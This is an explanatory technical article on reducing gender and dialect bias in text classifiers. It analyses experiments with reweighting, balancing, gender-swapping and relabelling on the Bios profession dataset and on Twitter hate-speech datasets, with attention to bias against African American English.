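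Balancing seems easier to get right, and down-sampling is also much faster. In the first experiment, training on the down-sampled data took 0.3 times as long as ordinary training, compared with 2.4 times for adversarial training and 6.3 times for nullspace projection. Developers can also combine balancing with one of these other methods. Reweighting followed by nullspace projection gave the smallest gap in that experiment, 5.6 points, but accuracy was only 73.6%.

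FairBatch, which draws more texts from cells where the classifier does badly, may be the better choice when accuracy matters most. In the test by Shen and colleagues, it reduced the gap to 10.8 and lowered accuracy by only 0.4 points.

### Why a gap remains

The best reweighted classifier still had a gap of 7 points. One likely reason is that some cells are tiny. Eshuijs and colleagues repeated their experiment on only the eight professions with at least 1,000 test biographies of each gender. Reweighting then cut the gap from 8.3 points to 2.4, while accuracy fell only from 86.8% to 86.3%. Those eight professions are also less lopsided than the rest, ranging from 36% women among dentists to 62% among psychologists, so it's unclear whether reweighting worked better because of more data or a milder imbalance.

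Part of the remaining gap is noise. The test set contains about a quarter of the 136 female rappers, or 34, so one more mistake on them changes their true-positive rate by about 3 points. By a rough calculation from the published counts, a classifier with a 75% chance of recognising each person, man or woman, in every profession would still show a gap of three or four points on this test set by chance.

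Weights can also overcorrect. One of the classifiers that Eshuijs and colleagues tested, a simple linear method that learns from rewards, tended to recognise the majority gender in each profession better, such as women among nurses, when no weights were used. With weights, it recognised the minority better than the majority. The combined gap fell only from 15.5 to 12.2, and it doesn't show this change of direction because it squares each profession's gap.

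### Gender signals that survive balancing

Research on images had already given a reason for caution in 2018. Wang and colleagues measured how well a separate program could guess a person's gender from a classifier's outputs alone. One of their datasets was imSitu, which contains photographs labelled with actions such as cooking or lifting. They compared these guesses with guesses from the true labels, using equal numbers of men and women so that random guessing would be right half the time.

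Before balancing, the program guessed gender correctly 68% of the time from imSitu's true labels and 77% of the time from the classifier's outputs. Conditional balance lowered the first figure to 54%, close to chance, but the second only to 75%. On COCO, the other dataset, accuracy from the outputs fell from 70% to 63%. Balancing also made recognition worse. The F1 score, which penalises both missed and wrong labels, dropped from 40 to 34 on imSitu and from 54 to 43 on COCO.

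The researchers blamed unlabelled features, such as the children in the cooking pictures. Adding adversarial training to the balanced data reduced the program's success to 57% on imSitu and 55% on COCO, but recognition declined further.

These results concern a different quantity from the true-positive gap, though they are sometimes taken to mean that balancing doesn't work. A classifier's raw scores can reveal gender even if it recognises men and women in a profession equally often. When Eshuijs and colleagues gave their reweighted Bios classifier the person's gender as an extra input, the gap went from 7.1 to 7.2. When they instead removed gender information from the BERT features, it went to 7.4. Neither change is larger than the variation between runs. Once the training data was balanced within professions, the amount of gender information available to the classifier seems to have had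 little effect on the gap.

### Swapping genders in abusive tweets

Park and colleagues measured the effects of gender-swapping in 2018, using about 18,000 tweets, a third of them labelled sexist. To test for bias, they generated 1,152 short sentences from templates, in pairs that differed only in a word such as "man" or "woman". Half of the vocabulary was offensive. A fair classifier should treat both sentences in a pair alike.

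The best result came from a recurrent neural network, which reads a text word by word. Swapping reduced the difference between its false-positive rates for male and female sentences from 25 points to 4, and the difference between its false-negative rates from 30 points to 4. Two other kinds of network improved less, and one still had differences of 10 and 16 points.

Swapping reduced performance on real tweets only slightly. For the recurrent network, AUC fell from 0.887 to 0.879. AUC is the probability that the classifier gives a random sexist tweet a higher score than a random harmless one, and 0.5 is guessing. On the template sentences, however, AUC was only 0.633 before swapping and 0.657 after, so although the classifier now treated the genders evenly in these sentences, it could still barely classify them. Since the templates vary the person mentioned, the experiment doesn't measure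 how the classifier treats tweets written by women.

### Newer language models

Newer language models still show gender gaps on Bios. *Bi-directional Bias Attribution* (2026) tests Llama-3.1, an open model from Meta, on a smaller version of the dataset. Without any bias correction, the model had an accuracy of 72.4% and a true-positive gap of 28.5 points. The smaller dataset probably inflates that gap, for the same reason as the small cells discussed above.

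Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026) directly tested balancing in *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*. They fine-tuned six open models, with 1.5 to 12 billion parameters, which means they trained the existing models further, to tell attorneys from paralegals. This changed the whole model, unlike the experiments with frozen BERT. In the skewed training set, 95% of the attorneys were men and 95% of the paralegals were women. The test set reversed these proportions, so a model that relied on gender would do badly.

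Models trained on the skewed data did worse than guessing. Their average AUC was 0.378 when they learned only to predict the answer, and 0.271 when they also learned to predict the text of the biographies. After training on gender-balanced data, the figures were 0.945 and 0.938.

The paper's mathematics shows why balancing within each profession can have such a large effect. For a biography of a person of gender $g$, an ideally trained classifier computes

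$$\text{log-odds of paralegal}=c+\log\frac{P(g\mid\text{paralegal})}{P(g\mid\text{attorney})}$$

where $c$ is what the job-related content alone implies. In the skewed data, the fraction is 19 for women and 1/19 for men. A woman's odds of getting the label "paralegal" are therefore 361 times those of a man with the same job description. Conditional balance makes the fraction 1 for both genders, its logarithm is zero, and only $c$ remains. Demographic balance multiplies the fraction by the same number for both genders, so the ratio between their odds stays at 361.

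The formula assumes that male and female attorneys describe their work in the same way. If they don't, their descriptions give clues to gender, as the unlabelled children did in the photographs, and balancing the counts may not remove all of the bias.

The gender link in the experiment is also stronger than in real data. In the original training biographies, 38% of the attorneys and 85% of the paralegals are women, which gives a ratio of about 9 by the same formula. Matton and colleagues trained each model only once per setting and tested on 582 biographies. They report how well the models rank biographies when the gender link reverses, so their figures are not directly comparable with the true-positive gaps above.

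Only 173 real biographies of male paralegals were available for training, and the balanced set needed about 500. The researchers therefore had another language model, Claude Opus, rewrite biographies of women as biographies of men, which swaps gender without a word list. They also edited the same number of attorney biographies so that signs of editing wouldn't reveal the profession.

They also found that the swap can be done after training instead. They gave the models trained on skewed data a male and a female version of each test biography and averaged the two predictions. AUC rose to 0.945 and 0.913, close to the results of balanced training. But the predicted probabilities were off by 15 to 18 percentage points on average, compared with 7 or 8 for the models trained on balanced data.

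## The hate-speech experiment that helped gender but not race

Maronikolakis, Baader and Schütze (2022), in *Analyzing Hate Speech Data along Racial, Gender and Intersectional Axes*, balanced a hate-speech training set for gender and dialect together. They measured how often a classifier judged each group's tweets harmless. After balancing, the rate was the same for masculine and feminine tweets, but the gap between Standard American English (SAE) and African American English (AAE) tweets grew from 48 to 50 percentage points. The abstract concludes that balancing can produce "fairer models with regards to gender, but not race".

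The figures show that pattern, but they are weak evidence about either attribute. The rates for men and women are equal overall, but there is a large gender gap among SAE tweets. For race, the researchers almost certainly used demographic balance, which leaves the link between dialect and label as strong as before.

### The tweets and the two training sets

The tweets come from Davidson, Warmsley and colleagues (2017), in *Automated Hate Speech Detection and the Problem of Offensive Language*. The team searched Twitter for words and phrases that internet users had reported as hate speech. The search led to 33,458 users, whose timelines held 85.4 million tweets. From those, the team drew about 25,000 tweets that contained a listed term. At least three paid workers labeled each tweet as hate speech, offensive language or neither, and the majority's choice became its label.

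Most of the tweets were labelled "offensive". *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) reports 19,190 offensive tweets, 1,430 hateful ones and 4,163 with neither label. Maronikolakis and colleagues call this last category "neutral". Some neutral tweets are in the dataset only because they contain a word on the list that is usually innocent, such as "bird" or "charlie".

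The dataset doesn't record who wrote the tweets, so Maronikolakis and colleagues used software to infer dialect and gender from the text. A "masculine" tweet is one that the software attributes to a man. They then trained BERT on two sets of tweets. The balanced set contained:

- 3,000 AAE tweets and 3,000 SAE tweets
- 1,750 masculine tweets and 1,750 feminine tweets
- 8,000 tweets that the paper describes as neutral

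The other set had the same number of tweets, drawn at random, so that the amount of data would not cause any difference in results.

The paper also uses "neutral" as a label, but the 8,000 neutral tweets must be tweets without a dialect or gender group, because the whole dataset has only 4,163 tweets with the neutral label. The results support this reading. Several thousand extra harmless tweets in training would have made the classifier label more tweets neutral in general, but it labeled fewer neutral for three of the four groups.

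The two training sets were also not very different. The balanced set has between 14,000 and 17,500 tweets, depending on how many have both a dialect and a gender. That is 56% to 71% of the dataset, so a random set of the same size would, on average, share more than half of its tweets with the balanced one. About half of the balanced set is tweets without a group, which the researchers did not balance.

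### The change in predictions

The table gives the share of each group's tweets that the classifier called neutral. It called the rest offensive or hateful.

| | Random training set (%) | Balanced training set (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Masculine | 33.8 | 25.3 |
| Feminine | 27.7 | 25.4 |
| Masculine minus feminine | 6.1 | −0.1 |
| SAE | 53.1 | 54.3 |
| AAE | 4.9 | 4.3 |
| SAE minus AAE | 48.2 | 50.0 |

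The gender gap nearly closed because the classifier flagged more tweets by both genders, with a much larger increase for masculine tweets. The number flagged per 1,000 rose from 662 to 747 for masculine tweets and from 723 to 746 for feminine tweets. Whether this is an improvement depends on whether the newly flagged tweets should have been flagged, which the parity gap doesn't measure.

An accuracy figure for the balanced classifier would help settle the matter, but the researchers don't give one. They also report no significance tests or repeated training runs, whereas Han and colleagues averaged five runs in their Bios experiment. Chance could have affected the result, because the original gender gap was small. If the test set had 500 tweets for each gender, for example, the margin of error on a 6.1-point gap would be almost six points either way, before counting variation between training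 runs.

The 48-point racial gap is too large to be due to chance, but its rise to 50 points could easily be, so the experiment is not evidence that balancing worsened the treatment of AAE tweets. The safer reading is that the gap did not change.

### The gender gap within SAE

In their 2022 study, Maronikolakis and colleagues also looked at combined groups, such as masculine AAE tweets. *Intersectional Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Datasets* (2020) had already done this for the labels in another dataset of 99,996 tweets. It found that annotators were up to 3.7 times more likely to label African American tweets abusive than other tweets, and up to 77% more likely to label tweets by African American men hateful. The 2022 study reports a similar bias in labels against masculine AAE tweets.

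Among SAE tweets, the predictions favour men. After balancing, the classifier labelled 71.0% of masculine SAE tweets neutral but only 52.3% of feminine ones, even though the overall neutral rates for the two genders are nearly identical.

Both can be true if men's and women's tweets contain different mixes of dialects. The following calculation is not in the paper. Assume that every tweet with a gender is either AAE or SAE, and that the classifier calls 4.3% of AAE tweets neutral for both genders. Let $s_m$ and $s_f$ be the shares of masculine and feminine tweets that are SAE. The overall rates then require

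$$71.0\,s_m+4.3\,(1-s_m)=25.3\quad\Rightarrow\quad s_m\approx 0.31$$

$$52.3\,s_f+4.3\,(1-s_f)=25.4\quad\Rightarrow\quad s_f\approx 0.44$$

If 31% of the masculine tweets and 44% of the feminine tweets were SAE, the classifier would call the same share of each gender's tweets neutral. It would call masculine SAE tweets neutral more often than feminine ones, but more of the masculine tweets would be AAE, which it almost always flags. If 38% of the tweets were SAE for both genders, it would call 29.6% of masculine tweets neutral and 22.5% of feminine ones, a gap of seven points.

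The calculation shows how equal totals can arise from unequal treatment, but the true mix may be different. The paper's counts for the combined groups do not add up to its totals for the single groups, so they can't confirm the shares. If both classifiers were tested on the same tweets, the mix was the same before and after balancing, so a difference in mix does not by itself explain why the overall gender gap shrank. With that mix, the randomly trained classifier would also have needed to call about 97% of masculine SAE tweets neutral to reach its overall rate of 33.8%, which is hard to believe. This suggests that the assumptions are too simple, probably because many of the tweets with a gender had no clear dialect.

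Balancing each attribute separately doesn't prevent such a mix in the training data either. A training set could have 1,750 masculine tweets, of which 1,200 are AAE and 550 SAE, and 1,750 feminine tweets with those numbers reversed. It would be balanced by both gender and dialect, with 1,750 tweets in each group. But if annotators labelled 2.8% of the AAE tweets and 51.8% of the SAE tweets neutral, as they did in the Davidson data, then 18% of the masculine tweets and 36% of the feminine ones would be neutral. A classifier could then learn to treat masculine language as a sign that a tweet isn't neutral. To prevent this, the researchers would have had to balance the four combinations of dialect and gender.

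### Why the racial gap stayed

According to the paper, the researchers preserved the original label distributions when they sampled the tweets. If this refers to the distribution within each group, the balanced set had 3,000 AAE tweets, about 84 of them neutral, and 3,000 SAE tweets, about 1,554 of them neutral. The two groups would be equal in size, but a classifier could learn to treat AAE as a sign of offence just as easily as before.

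Whatever the group sizes, the odds that a tweet is labeled neutral stay at 0.518/0.482, or 1.07, for SAE and 0.028/0.972, or 0.029, for AAE, so they are always 37 times as high for SAE. The link with gender seems to have been much weaker. In the randomly trained classifier's predictions, the odds of "neutral" were only 1.3 times as high for masculine tweets as for feminine ones, though the proper comparison would use the labels for each gender.

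The paper's phrase "original label distributions" could also mean the mix of labels in the training set as a whole. In that case, the researchers might have given both dialects the same share of neutral tweets. That share could not have been the SAE rate, however, because matching it would have required 1,554 neutral AAE tweets. Only 2.8% of AAE tweets were neutral, so supplying that many would have taken 55,500 AAE tweets, more than twice the size of the whole dataset.

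Even matching the dataset's overall rate of 17% would have required about 500 neutral AAE tweets. *Mitigating Racial Biases in Toxic Language Detection with an Equity-Based Ensemble Framework* (2021) counts 4,878 AAE tweets in the Davidson data and reports that 98% of them are labeled toxic, meaning offensive or hateful, which leaves roughly 100 neutral ones. A different rule for inferring dialect would change the count, but probably not enough to reach 500.

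Demographic balance is by far the most likely reading, because the classifier called 54.3% of SAE tweets neutral, close to the 51.8% in the original labels. It would have been very unlikely to do so if the training data had equal rates at the AAE level, with about 3% of tweets neutral in both dialects.

The same count suggests that the dataset was short of neutral AAE tweets, not AAE tweets overall, so there was little to fix by equalising the totals. Achieving conditional balance on the 6,000 dialect tweets by reweighting would have meant giving each of the 84 neutral AAE tweets a weight of almost 10 and each neutral SAE tweet about 0.5. One neutral AAE tweet would then count as much as 18 or 19 neutral SAE tweets.

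### Parity against the labels

The choice of measure also made a fair result for race almost impossible. The share of tweets that annotators labeled neutral was 49 percentage points higher for SAE than for AAE. A classifier that reproduced every label would have a parity gap of 49 points on similar tweets, and the two trained classifiers had gaps of 48 and 50. To close the gap on 1,000 tweets of each dialect, a classifier would have to assign a different label from the annotators' to at least 490 of the 2,000 tweets.

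So the racial gap shows that BERT learned the pattern in the labels, but not how often it flagged harmless AAE tweets, which is the error that matters most to the people who wrote them. The false-positive gap might have fallen after balancing while the parity gap stayed the same.

Sap and colleagues measured errors on the Davidson data with a different neural network and no balancing. Among tweets not labeled "offensive", the network wrongly gave that label to 46.3% of those in AAE, compared with 9.0% of those in white-aligned English, their term for roughly the same category as SAE. This is strong evidence of unequal errors, but the AAE figure combines harmless tweets called offensive with hateful tweets called merely offensive. In the 2021 count, 4% of AAE tweets were hateful and only about 2% neutral, so the share of harmless AAE tweets that the network flagged could be well above or below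 46%.

Overall accuracy would not have revealed the problem, because the same network correctly classified 94.3% of AAE tweets and only 87.5% of white-aligned ones. When annotators have labelled nearly all of a group's tweets offensive, a classifier can get high accuracy by calling all of them offensive, even though it misclassifies the few harmless ones.

### The researchers' explanation

Maronikolakis and colleagues suggest that balancing did not help AAE because the annotations were biased. If annotators labelled ordinary AAE tweets as offensive, changing the number of those tweets would not correct the labels. This is plausible, since Sap and colleagues found that annotators judged AAE tweets less harshly when told about the dialect.

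The experiment does not test this hypothesis, though, because demographic balance would have left the racial gap in place even if every label had been correct. If the annotators had made no mistakes and the search for listed words had brought in an unusually offensive selection of AAE tweets, the dialects would still have had neutral rates of 2.8% and 51.8%. The sampling would have preserved those rates, and BERT would have learned the same association. An experiment could separate the two explanations by correcting the labels and keeping the same tweets, or by correcting the selection of tweets and leaving the labeling alone.

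The explanation also fits the gender result poorly. The researchers report biased labels for masculine tweets too, and the balancing kept those labels. If biased labels prevented balancing from working for dialect, they should also have hindered it for gender, unless the gender labels were much less biased.

### Related tests on other tweets

No one seems to have directly replicated the experiment. *Disentangling Hate Across Target Identities* (Jin, Wanner and Koya, 2024) cites it for the finding that some combinations of attributes, such as masculine and AAE, can amplify bias, but the paper's own tests concern the groups that a text mentions and do not repeat the balancing.

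The closest comparison comes from Iftimie and Zinn (2020), in *Evaluating Simple Debiasing Techniques in RoBERTa-based Hate Speech Detection Models*. They used the Founta dataset, about 100,000 tweets that crowd workers labelled normal, spam, abusive or hateful. They trained RoBERTa, a language model similar to BERT, on two versions of the data, both with equal numbers of AAE and SAE tweets. In one version, each dialect roughly kept its original mix of labels, as in demographic balance. In the other, both dialects had the same mix, as in conditional balance. This comparison is useful because it varies the label mix, which is probably why the 2022 attempt failed.

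Iftimie and Zinn repeated the test with two labels, combining normal with spam and abusive with hateful. The gaps in the table are percentage-point differences between AAE and SAE.

| | Original label mix | Same label mix |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Four labels: accuracy (%) | 80.1 | 77.7 |
| Four labels: gap in recognising normal tweets | 18.6 | 19.9 |
| Two labels: accuracy (%) | 94.2 | 91.2 |
| Two labels: false-positive gap | 10.7 | 9.8 |
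| Two labels: gap in recognising abusive tweets | 9.8 | 4.9 |

Giving both dialects the same label mix lowered accuracy by two or three points and hardly changed how much more often the classifier flagged harmless tweets in AAE than in the other dialect. (The appendix gives the first accuracy figure as 81.4% instead of 80.1%, which would make the loss larger.) The only clear gain was in recognising abusive tweets with two labels, where the gap between dialects halved. On this evidence, switching from demographic to conditional balance would not have been enough to make the 2022 experiment work for race.

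The paper also reports "false positive rates" for the two-label version, but these must be shares of all tweets, harmless or not, because for each dialect the rates for the abusive and normal labels and the accuracy add up to 100%, apart from rounding. AAE has a smaller proportion of harmless tweets in this dataset, so the same share of all tweets means a much higher error rate among the harmless ones. The paper's rates for the abusive label are 4.4% for AAE and 2.7% for SAE with the original mix, and 6.2% and 7.7% with the same mix, so the disadvantage seems to move to SAE. The gaps in the table are calculated from harmless tweets only, and they show AAE still about 10 points worse off.

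Iftimie and Zinn then added two kinds of adversarial training, aimed at dialect rather than gender. They conclude that this training reduced the disparity more when the dialects had the same label mix, but the gap in recognising normal tweets doesn't support that. Depending on the method, the gap fell to 13.5 or 16.2 points with the original label mix, and to 13.5 or 15.0 points when the dialects had the same mix.

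This test has some of the same weaknesses as the 2022 experiment. The paper reports a single result for each setup, so small differences between columns may be noise. The labels come from crowd workers and may be biased in both versions. Harmless AAE tweets are also scarce. In the 2021 count, only 1,265 tweets in the Founta data were AAE, and 84% of those were toxic, compared with 26% of SAE tweets. That would leave about 200 harmless AAE tweets. Iftimie and Zinn assigned each tweet to whichever of the two dialects was more probable, a looser rule that would have given them more. But they balanced the dialects by discarding SAE tweets, which added no harmless AAE tweets.

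## Biased labels and biased collection in hate-speech data

Harmless AAE tweets are scarce in both the Davidson and Founta data, and there are three possible reasons. The researchers may have collected few AAE tweets overall. The annotators may have labelled harmless AAE tweets offensive, which is annotation bias. Or the researchers' search may have picked up offensive AAE tweets and missed harmless ones, which is selection bias. Any of these can make a classifier flag too many AAE tweets, but balancing doesn't help equally with all of them.

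### The same counts with different causes

In the example of 1,000 tweets, 160 of the 200 AAE tweets and 240 of the 800 SAE tweets are labelled offensive. The earlier calculations assumed that every label was correct. Suppose instead that annotators mislabelled 100 of those 160 AAE tweets, so only 60 are offensive, and that all the other labels are correct. The true offensive rate is then 30% in both dialects, and the annotators' mistakes account for the whole difference in the labelled rates.

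Conditional balance doesn't correct those mistakes. AAE is the smaller group within both labels, so down-sampling keeps all 200 AAE tweets, including the 100 with wrong labels. Of the 140 harmless AAE tweets, 100 (71%) are still labeled "offensive". A word that only marks dialect no longer predicts the label, because 80% of the remaining SAE tweets are labeled "offensive" too. But the classifier also learns from the rest of the tweet, and harmless AAE phrases still appear mostly in tweets labeled "offensive".

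Reweighting for conditional balance gives each AAE tweet labelled offensive a weight of 1.25 and each one labelled neutral a weight of 7.5. The 100 harmless AAE tweets mislabelled as offensive then count as 125, and the 40 correctly labelled ones count as 300. This reduces the mislabelled share of harmless AAE from 71% to 29% by weight. If the annotators had made their mistakes at random, a classifier could learn from the reweighted data that harmless AAE is usually neutral.

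Annotators are more likely to make the same mistake repeatedly, though. Suppose all 100 mislabelled tweets contain a phrase that the annotators misunderstood, and none of the 40 neutral tweets do. Every harmless AAE tweet with that phrase then has the label "offensive", and reweighting doesn't change that. Correcting the labels would leave 60 offensive and 140 neutral AAE tweets, the same proportions as in SAE, and the developer would only have to deal with the difference in group size.

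Now suppose that all 160 labels are right, because the developer found the tweets by searching for swear words. No relabeling is needed, and conditional balance is a sensible remedy because it removes the link between dialect and label that the search created. But the developer has only 40 harmless AAE tweets, and each contains a swear word because they came from the same search. The training data therefore includes no ordinary AAE tweets about work or dinner.

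Having too few texts is the easiest problem to fix. If a developer had only 20 tweets in African American English (AAE), but they were correctly labelled and typical of the dialect, collecting more like them would be enough.

### What annotators do when they know the dialect

Sap and colleagues found that the more a tweet resembled African American English (AAE), the more likely annotators were to label it offensive. The correlation was 0.42 for the label "offensive" in the Davidson data and about 0.35 for "abusive" in the Founta data. Either wrong labels or a skewed search for tweets could produce such a correlation.

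To separate the two, the researchers kept the tweets the same and changed what the annotators knew. They took 1,351 tweets from the two datasets and had five Amazon Mechanical Turk workers judge each one. One group saw only the text, another also saw the dialect that software had inferred, and a third saw the text and the author's likely race. The table gives the percentage of "yes" answers for AAE tweets.

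| Is the tweet offensive? | Text only | Told the dialect | Told the likely race |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| To anyone | 42.5 | 33.1 | 30.1 |
| To the worker | 26.9 | 23.2 | 18.0 |

All the differences from the text-only group were statistically significant except the drop from 26.9% to 23.2%. This is the best direct evidence of annotation bias in these datasets, because a skewed search cannot explain why people judge the same tweets differently.

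The instructions weaken this evidence somewhat. Workers in both informed groups read that certain words, including the suffix "-ass", "are considered harmless" when Black people or AAE speakers use them. Those told the likely race also saw examples that labeled harmless tweets by Black authors "not toxic". Some workers may have just followed this guidance. Sap and colleagues add that workers may have wanted to avoid seeming prejudiced, and that about three quarters of them were white.

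The effect is also too small to account for the whole gap in the Davidson data. Telling workers the author's likely race removed 29% of the "yes" answers to the first question. If the same share of the offensive labels in the 1,000-tweet example changed, about 113 of the 200 AAE tweets (57%) would still be labeled offensive, compared with 30% of the SAE tweets. This comparison is rough because a dataset's label combines several workers' answers, and better-informed annotators might change more of them.

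Labels also vary with annotators' beliefs. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) describes a 2022 study in which annotators who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate African American English (AAE) as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic.

### The same pattern in five datasets

Davidson and colleagues found parity gaps with all five of the Twitter datasets on which they trained classifiers.

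| Training data | Annotators | Label | AAE tweets given the label (%) | SAE tweets given the label (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Waseem and Hovy | Researchers | Sexism | 8.3 | 4.8 |
| Waseem | Activists | Sexism | 2.3 | 1.2 |
| Davidson | Crowd workers | Offensive | 17.3 | 6.5 |
| Davidson | Crowd workers | Hate speech | 4.9 | 1.9 |
| Golbeck | Researchers | Harassment | 3.2 | 2.3 |
| Founta | Crowd workers | Abusive | 17.8 | 8.0 |
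| Founta | Crowd workers | Hate speech | 11.1 | 6.1 |

The only label that went to SAE tweets significantly more often was "racism" in the Waseem and Hovy data, and the classifier assigned it to fewer than 1% of tweets in either dialect. The pattern persisted when feminist and anti-racism activists labelled the data. The classifier trained on their labels, in the Waseem dataset, marked AAE tweets as sexist almost twice as often as SAE tweets. However, all five teams used search words at some stage, so the table can't show whether the labels or the searches caused the pattern.

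The researchers then compared only tweets that contained the same word, such as the form of the n-word ending in "-a", which many African Americans use without insult. Among tweets with this word, the classifier trained on the Davidson data called 57.8% of the AAE tweets hate speech and 41.8% offensive. For SAE tweets, the figures were 64.5% and 34.7%. It therefore flagged over 99% of the tweets in both dialects, as did the classifier trained on the Founta data.

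Tweets containing this word get nearly equal treatment in the two dialects, but AAE users bear most of the harm because the word appears in 2.25% of their tweets and only 0.15% of SAE tweets. The other word tested, "bitch", appears in 1.7% of AAE tweets and 0.5% of SAE tweets, and these two classifiers flagged practically every tweet that contained it.

These two words can account for at most 3.3 points of the 13.8-point overall gap. With the two Davidson labels combined, the classifier flagged 22.2% of AAE tweets and 8.4% of SAE tweets. Davidson and colleagues expect that other swear words and more innocent features of AAE account for the rest of the gap.

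Sap and colleagues also found that single words mostly did not explain the correlations between AAE and the labels. Leaving out all tweets with a given word hardly changed the correlations, with one exception. In the Founta data, leaving out tweets with the n-word ending in "-a" or its plural lowered the correlation with "hateful" from 0.14 to 0.05.

*Examining Racial Bias in an Online Abuse Corpus with Structural Topic Modeling* (Davidson and Bhattacharya, 2020) later showed which kinds of tweets are involved. The study used software to sort the vocabulary of 75,023 Founta tweets into 30 topics. Most topics had little connection with either AAE or abuse. Two consisted largely of cursing and were common in tweets labelled abusive or hateful. One of these included death wishes and personal attacks, and was less common in AAE tweets. The other was strongly linked to AAE, and its most typical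 tweets included one about putting up with "dusty" Mississippi for the sake of certain moments. Davidson and Bhattacharya doubt that their examples of this second topic were meant to be abusive, though they also found a racist imitation of AAE among its tweets.

### How a search for swear words leaves out harmless AAE

The word counts from Davidson and colleagues also show how much a search can change the mix of dialects. Their collection had 1.1 million AAE tweets and 14.5 million SAE tweets, so AAE made up 7%. A search for the n-word ending in "-a" would return about 25,000 AAE tweets and 22,000 SAE tweets, making AAE just over half of the results. Every result would contain a word that many annotators consider offensive.

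The Davidson data came from a search of this kind, using a list of terms from Hatebase, an online dictionary of hate speech. Davidson and colleagues say that AAE is overrepresented in the data because some AAE terms on the list are more common on Twitter than the other terms. The original team told annotators to judge the whole tweet rather than single words, but many still labelled tweets containing the n-word as offensive. The search and the annotators probably both contributed to the shortage of harmless AAE.

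This selection makes the AAE in these datasets very different from everyday AAE. In *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Xia, Field and Tsvetkov (2020) searched for 20 words from Hatebase and found at least one in about 20% of the texts in the hate-speech datasets, compared with about 2% in a general collection of tweets associated with African American users.

Xia and colleagues used adversarial training to make classifiers ignore dialect. The method failed on the Davidson data, where the share of non-offensive African American English (AAE) tweets that the classifier called offensive rose from 38.3% to 42.6%. The researchers attribute this to the test set, in which annotators had labelled 97% of the AAE tweets offensive or hateful, leaving only 49 non-offensive ones on which the classifier could improve.

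The small test set can't be the whole explanation. Xia and colleagues also ran the classifier on 20,000 tweets sampled from the general collection, which they assumed were all harmless. It labeled 23.7% of them offensive before adversarial training and 24.3% after. The training data probably contributed too, since it contained so few examples of harmless AAE.

The method worked better on the Founta data. In the test set, 71% of the AAE tweets were toxic, so there were more harmless ones to learn from. The share of harmless AAE tweets wrongly called abusive fell from 20.9% to 17.7%, and on the general sample it fell from 16.4% to 14.3%. Accuracy dropped by less than one point. But Xia and colleagues don't give matching error rates for SAE tweets, so it's unclear how much the gap between dialects narrowed.

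Zhou, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection*, also dropped the Davidson data from their main experiments. They tried to weaken the correlation between AAE and toxicity by discarding some of the tweets. But 83% of the original tweets were toxic, and most ways of selecting half of them made the correlation slightly stronger, raising it from 0.41 to between 0.42 and 0.44. One selection reduced it to 0.09, but only because 99.7% of the tweets it kept were toxic, so the labels hardly varied.

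With a training method aimed at dialect, the false positive rate on AAE tweets fell from 24.8% to 22.9%. These percentages would match 26 and 24 errors among 105 harmless tweets, so the improvement may be a difference of only two tweets.

A shortage of harmless examples can affect other groups in the same way. Sabadin and colleagues describe a 2021 test of four models on harmless sentences. The models classified sentences with ordinary swearing almost perfectly, but recognised as harmless only 18% to 40% of those with reclaimed slurs, which are insults that the targeted group has adopted for its own use. Sabadin and colleagues suggest that the training data contained plenty of harmless swearing but few harmless uses of slurs.

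### Equal label mixes on the Founta tweets

In Iftimie and Zinn's test, giving both dialects the same mix of labels left harmless AAE tweets at about the same disadvantage. This change should have helped a good deal if a skewed mix were the only problem. One would expect this result if many of the labels were wrong.

They had hoped adversarial training would reduce false positives on AAE tweets. It narrowed some of the gaps, but partly by making the classifier wrongly flag more SAE tweets instead. The classifier also missed fewer abusive SAE tweets. A classifier can treat the dialects more alike without treating AAE better, and if the training labels are wrong, it has little information about which AAE tweets are harmless.

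### Changing the labels

Zhou and colleagues compared correcting the labels with methods that leave them unchanged. They used about 86,000 non-spam tweets from the Founta data and combined "abusive" and "hateful" into a single label, "toxic". They trained their classifier, a large version of RoBERTa, three times for each method.

One method trains the classifier together with a simple model that sees only the tweet's estimated dialect. For tweet $i$, the pair's joint prediction is

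$$\hat p_i=\mathrm{softmax}\big(\log p_i+g(x_i)\log b_i\big)$$

Here $p_i$ is the main classifier's prediction, $b_i$ is the dialect model's prediction, and $g(x_i)$ is the learned weight given to the dialect model's prediction for this tweet. The softmax turns the result into probabilities. Since the dialect model already supplies whatever dialect can predict, learning it again would do little to reduce the main classifier's training loss. After training, the researchers use only the main classifier.

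The other methods discard two thirds of the training tweets. AFLite removes tweets that simple classifiers get right, on the theory that these contain superficial clues. DataMaps sorts tweets by how confident the classifier is in the given label over the course of training. A developer can then keep only the easy tweets, the hard ones, or the ambiguous ones, on which the classifier's confidence varies most.

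To relabel the data, the researchers assumed that translating a tweet from AAE into SAE should not change its label. They gave OpenAI's language model GPT-3 four example translations and had it translate the AAE tweets in the training data. If a tweet was labelled toxic but a classifier judged its translation harmless, they changed the label. They did this for 954 of the 8,260 AAE tweets labelled toxic, or 12%. One of the relabelled tweets said that someone needed anger management and used the n-word where the translation had "guy".

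The researchers measured each classifier's false positives on African American English (AAE) tweets in the Founta test set. They also compared how often it flagged tweets by Black and white authors who had stated their race in a survey. Nobody had labelled the survey tweets for toxicity, so the second measure is a parity gap, meaning a difference in flagging rates rather than error rates.

| Training data or method | Correlation of AAE with "toxic" | False positives on AAE (%) | Black authors flagged (%) | White authors flagged (%) | Gap (points) |
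| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original data | 0.41 | 16.8 | 12.6 | 7.2 | 5.4 |
| Joint training with a dialect model | – | 16.1 | 12.6 | 7.5 | 5.1 |
| Random third | 0.40 | 16.7 | 13.2 | 8.3 | 5.0 |
| AFLite | 0.36 | 16.8 | 11.6 | 7.3 | 4.3 |
| DataMaps, ambiguous | 0.30 | 16.0 | 12.2 | 6.8 | 5.4 |
| DataMaps, hard | 0.29 | 13.7 | 11.7 | 6.4 | 5.3 |
| DataMaps, easy | 0.53 | 19.5 | 16.3 | 8.5 | 7.8 |
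| Relabelled data | 0.35 | 12.7 | 10.6 | 6.9 | 3.7 |

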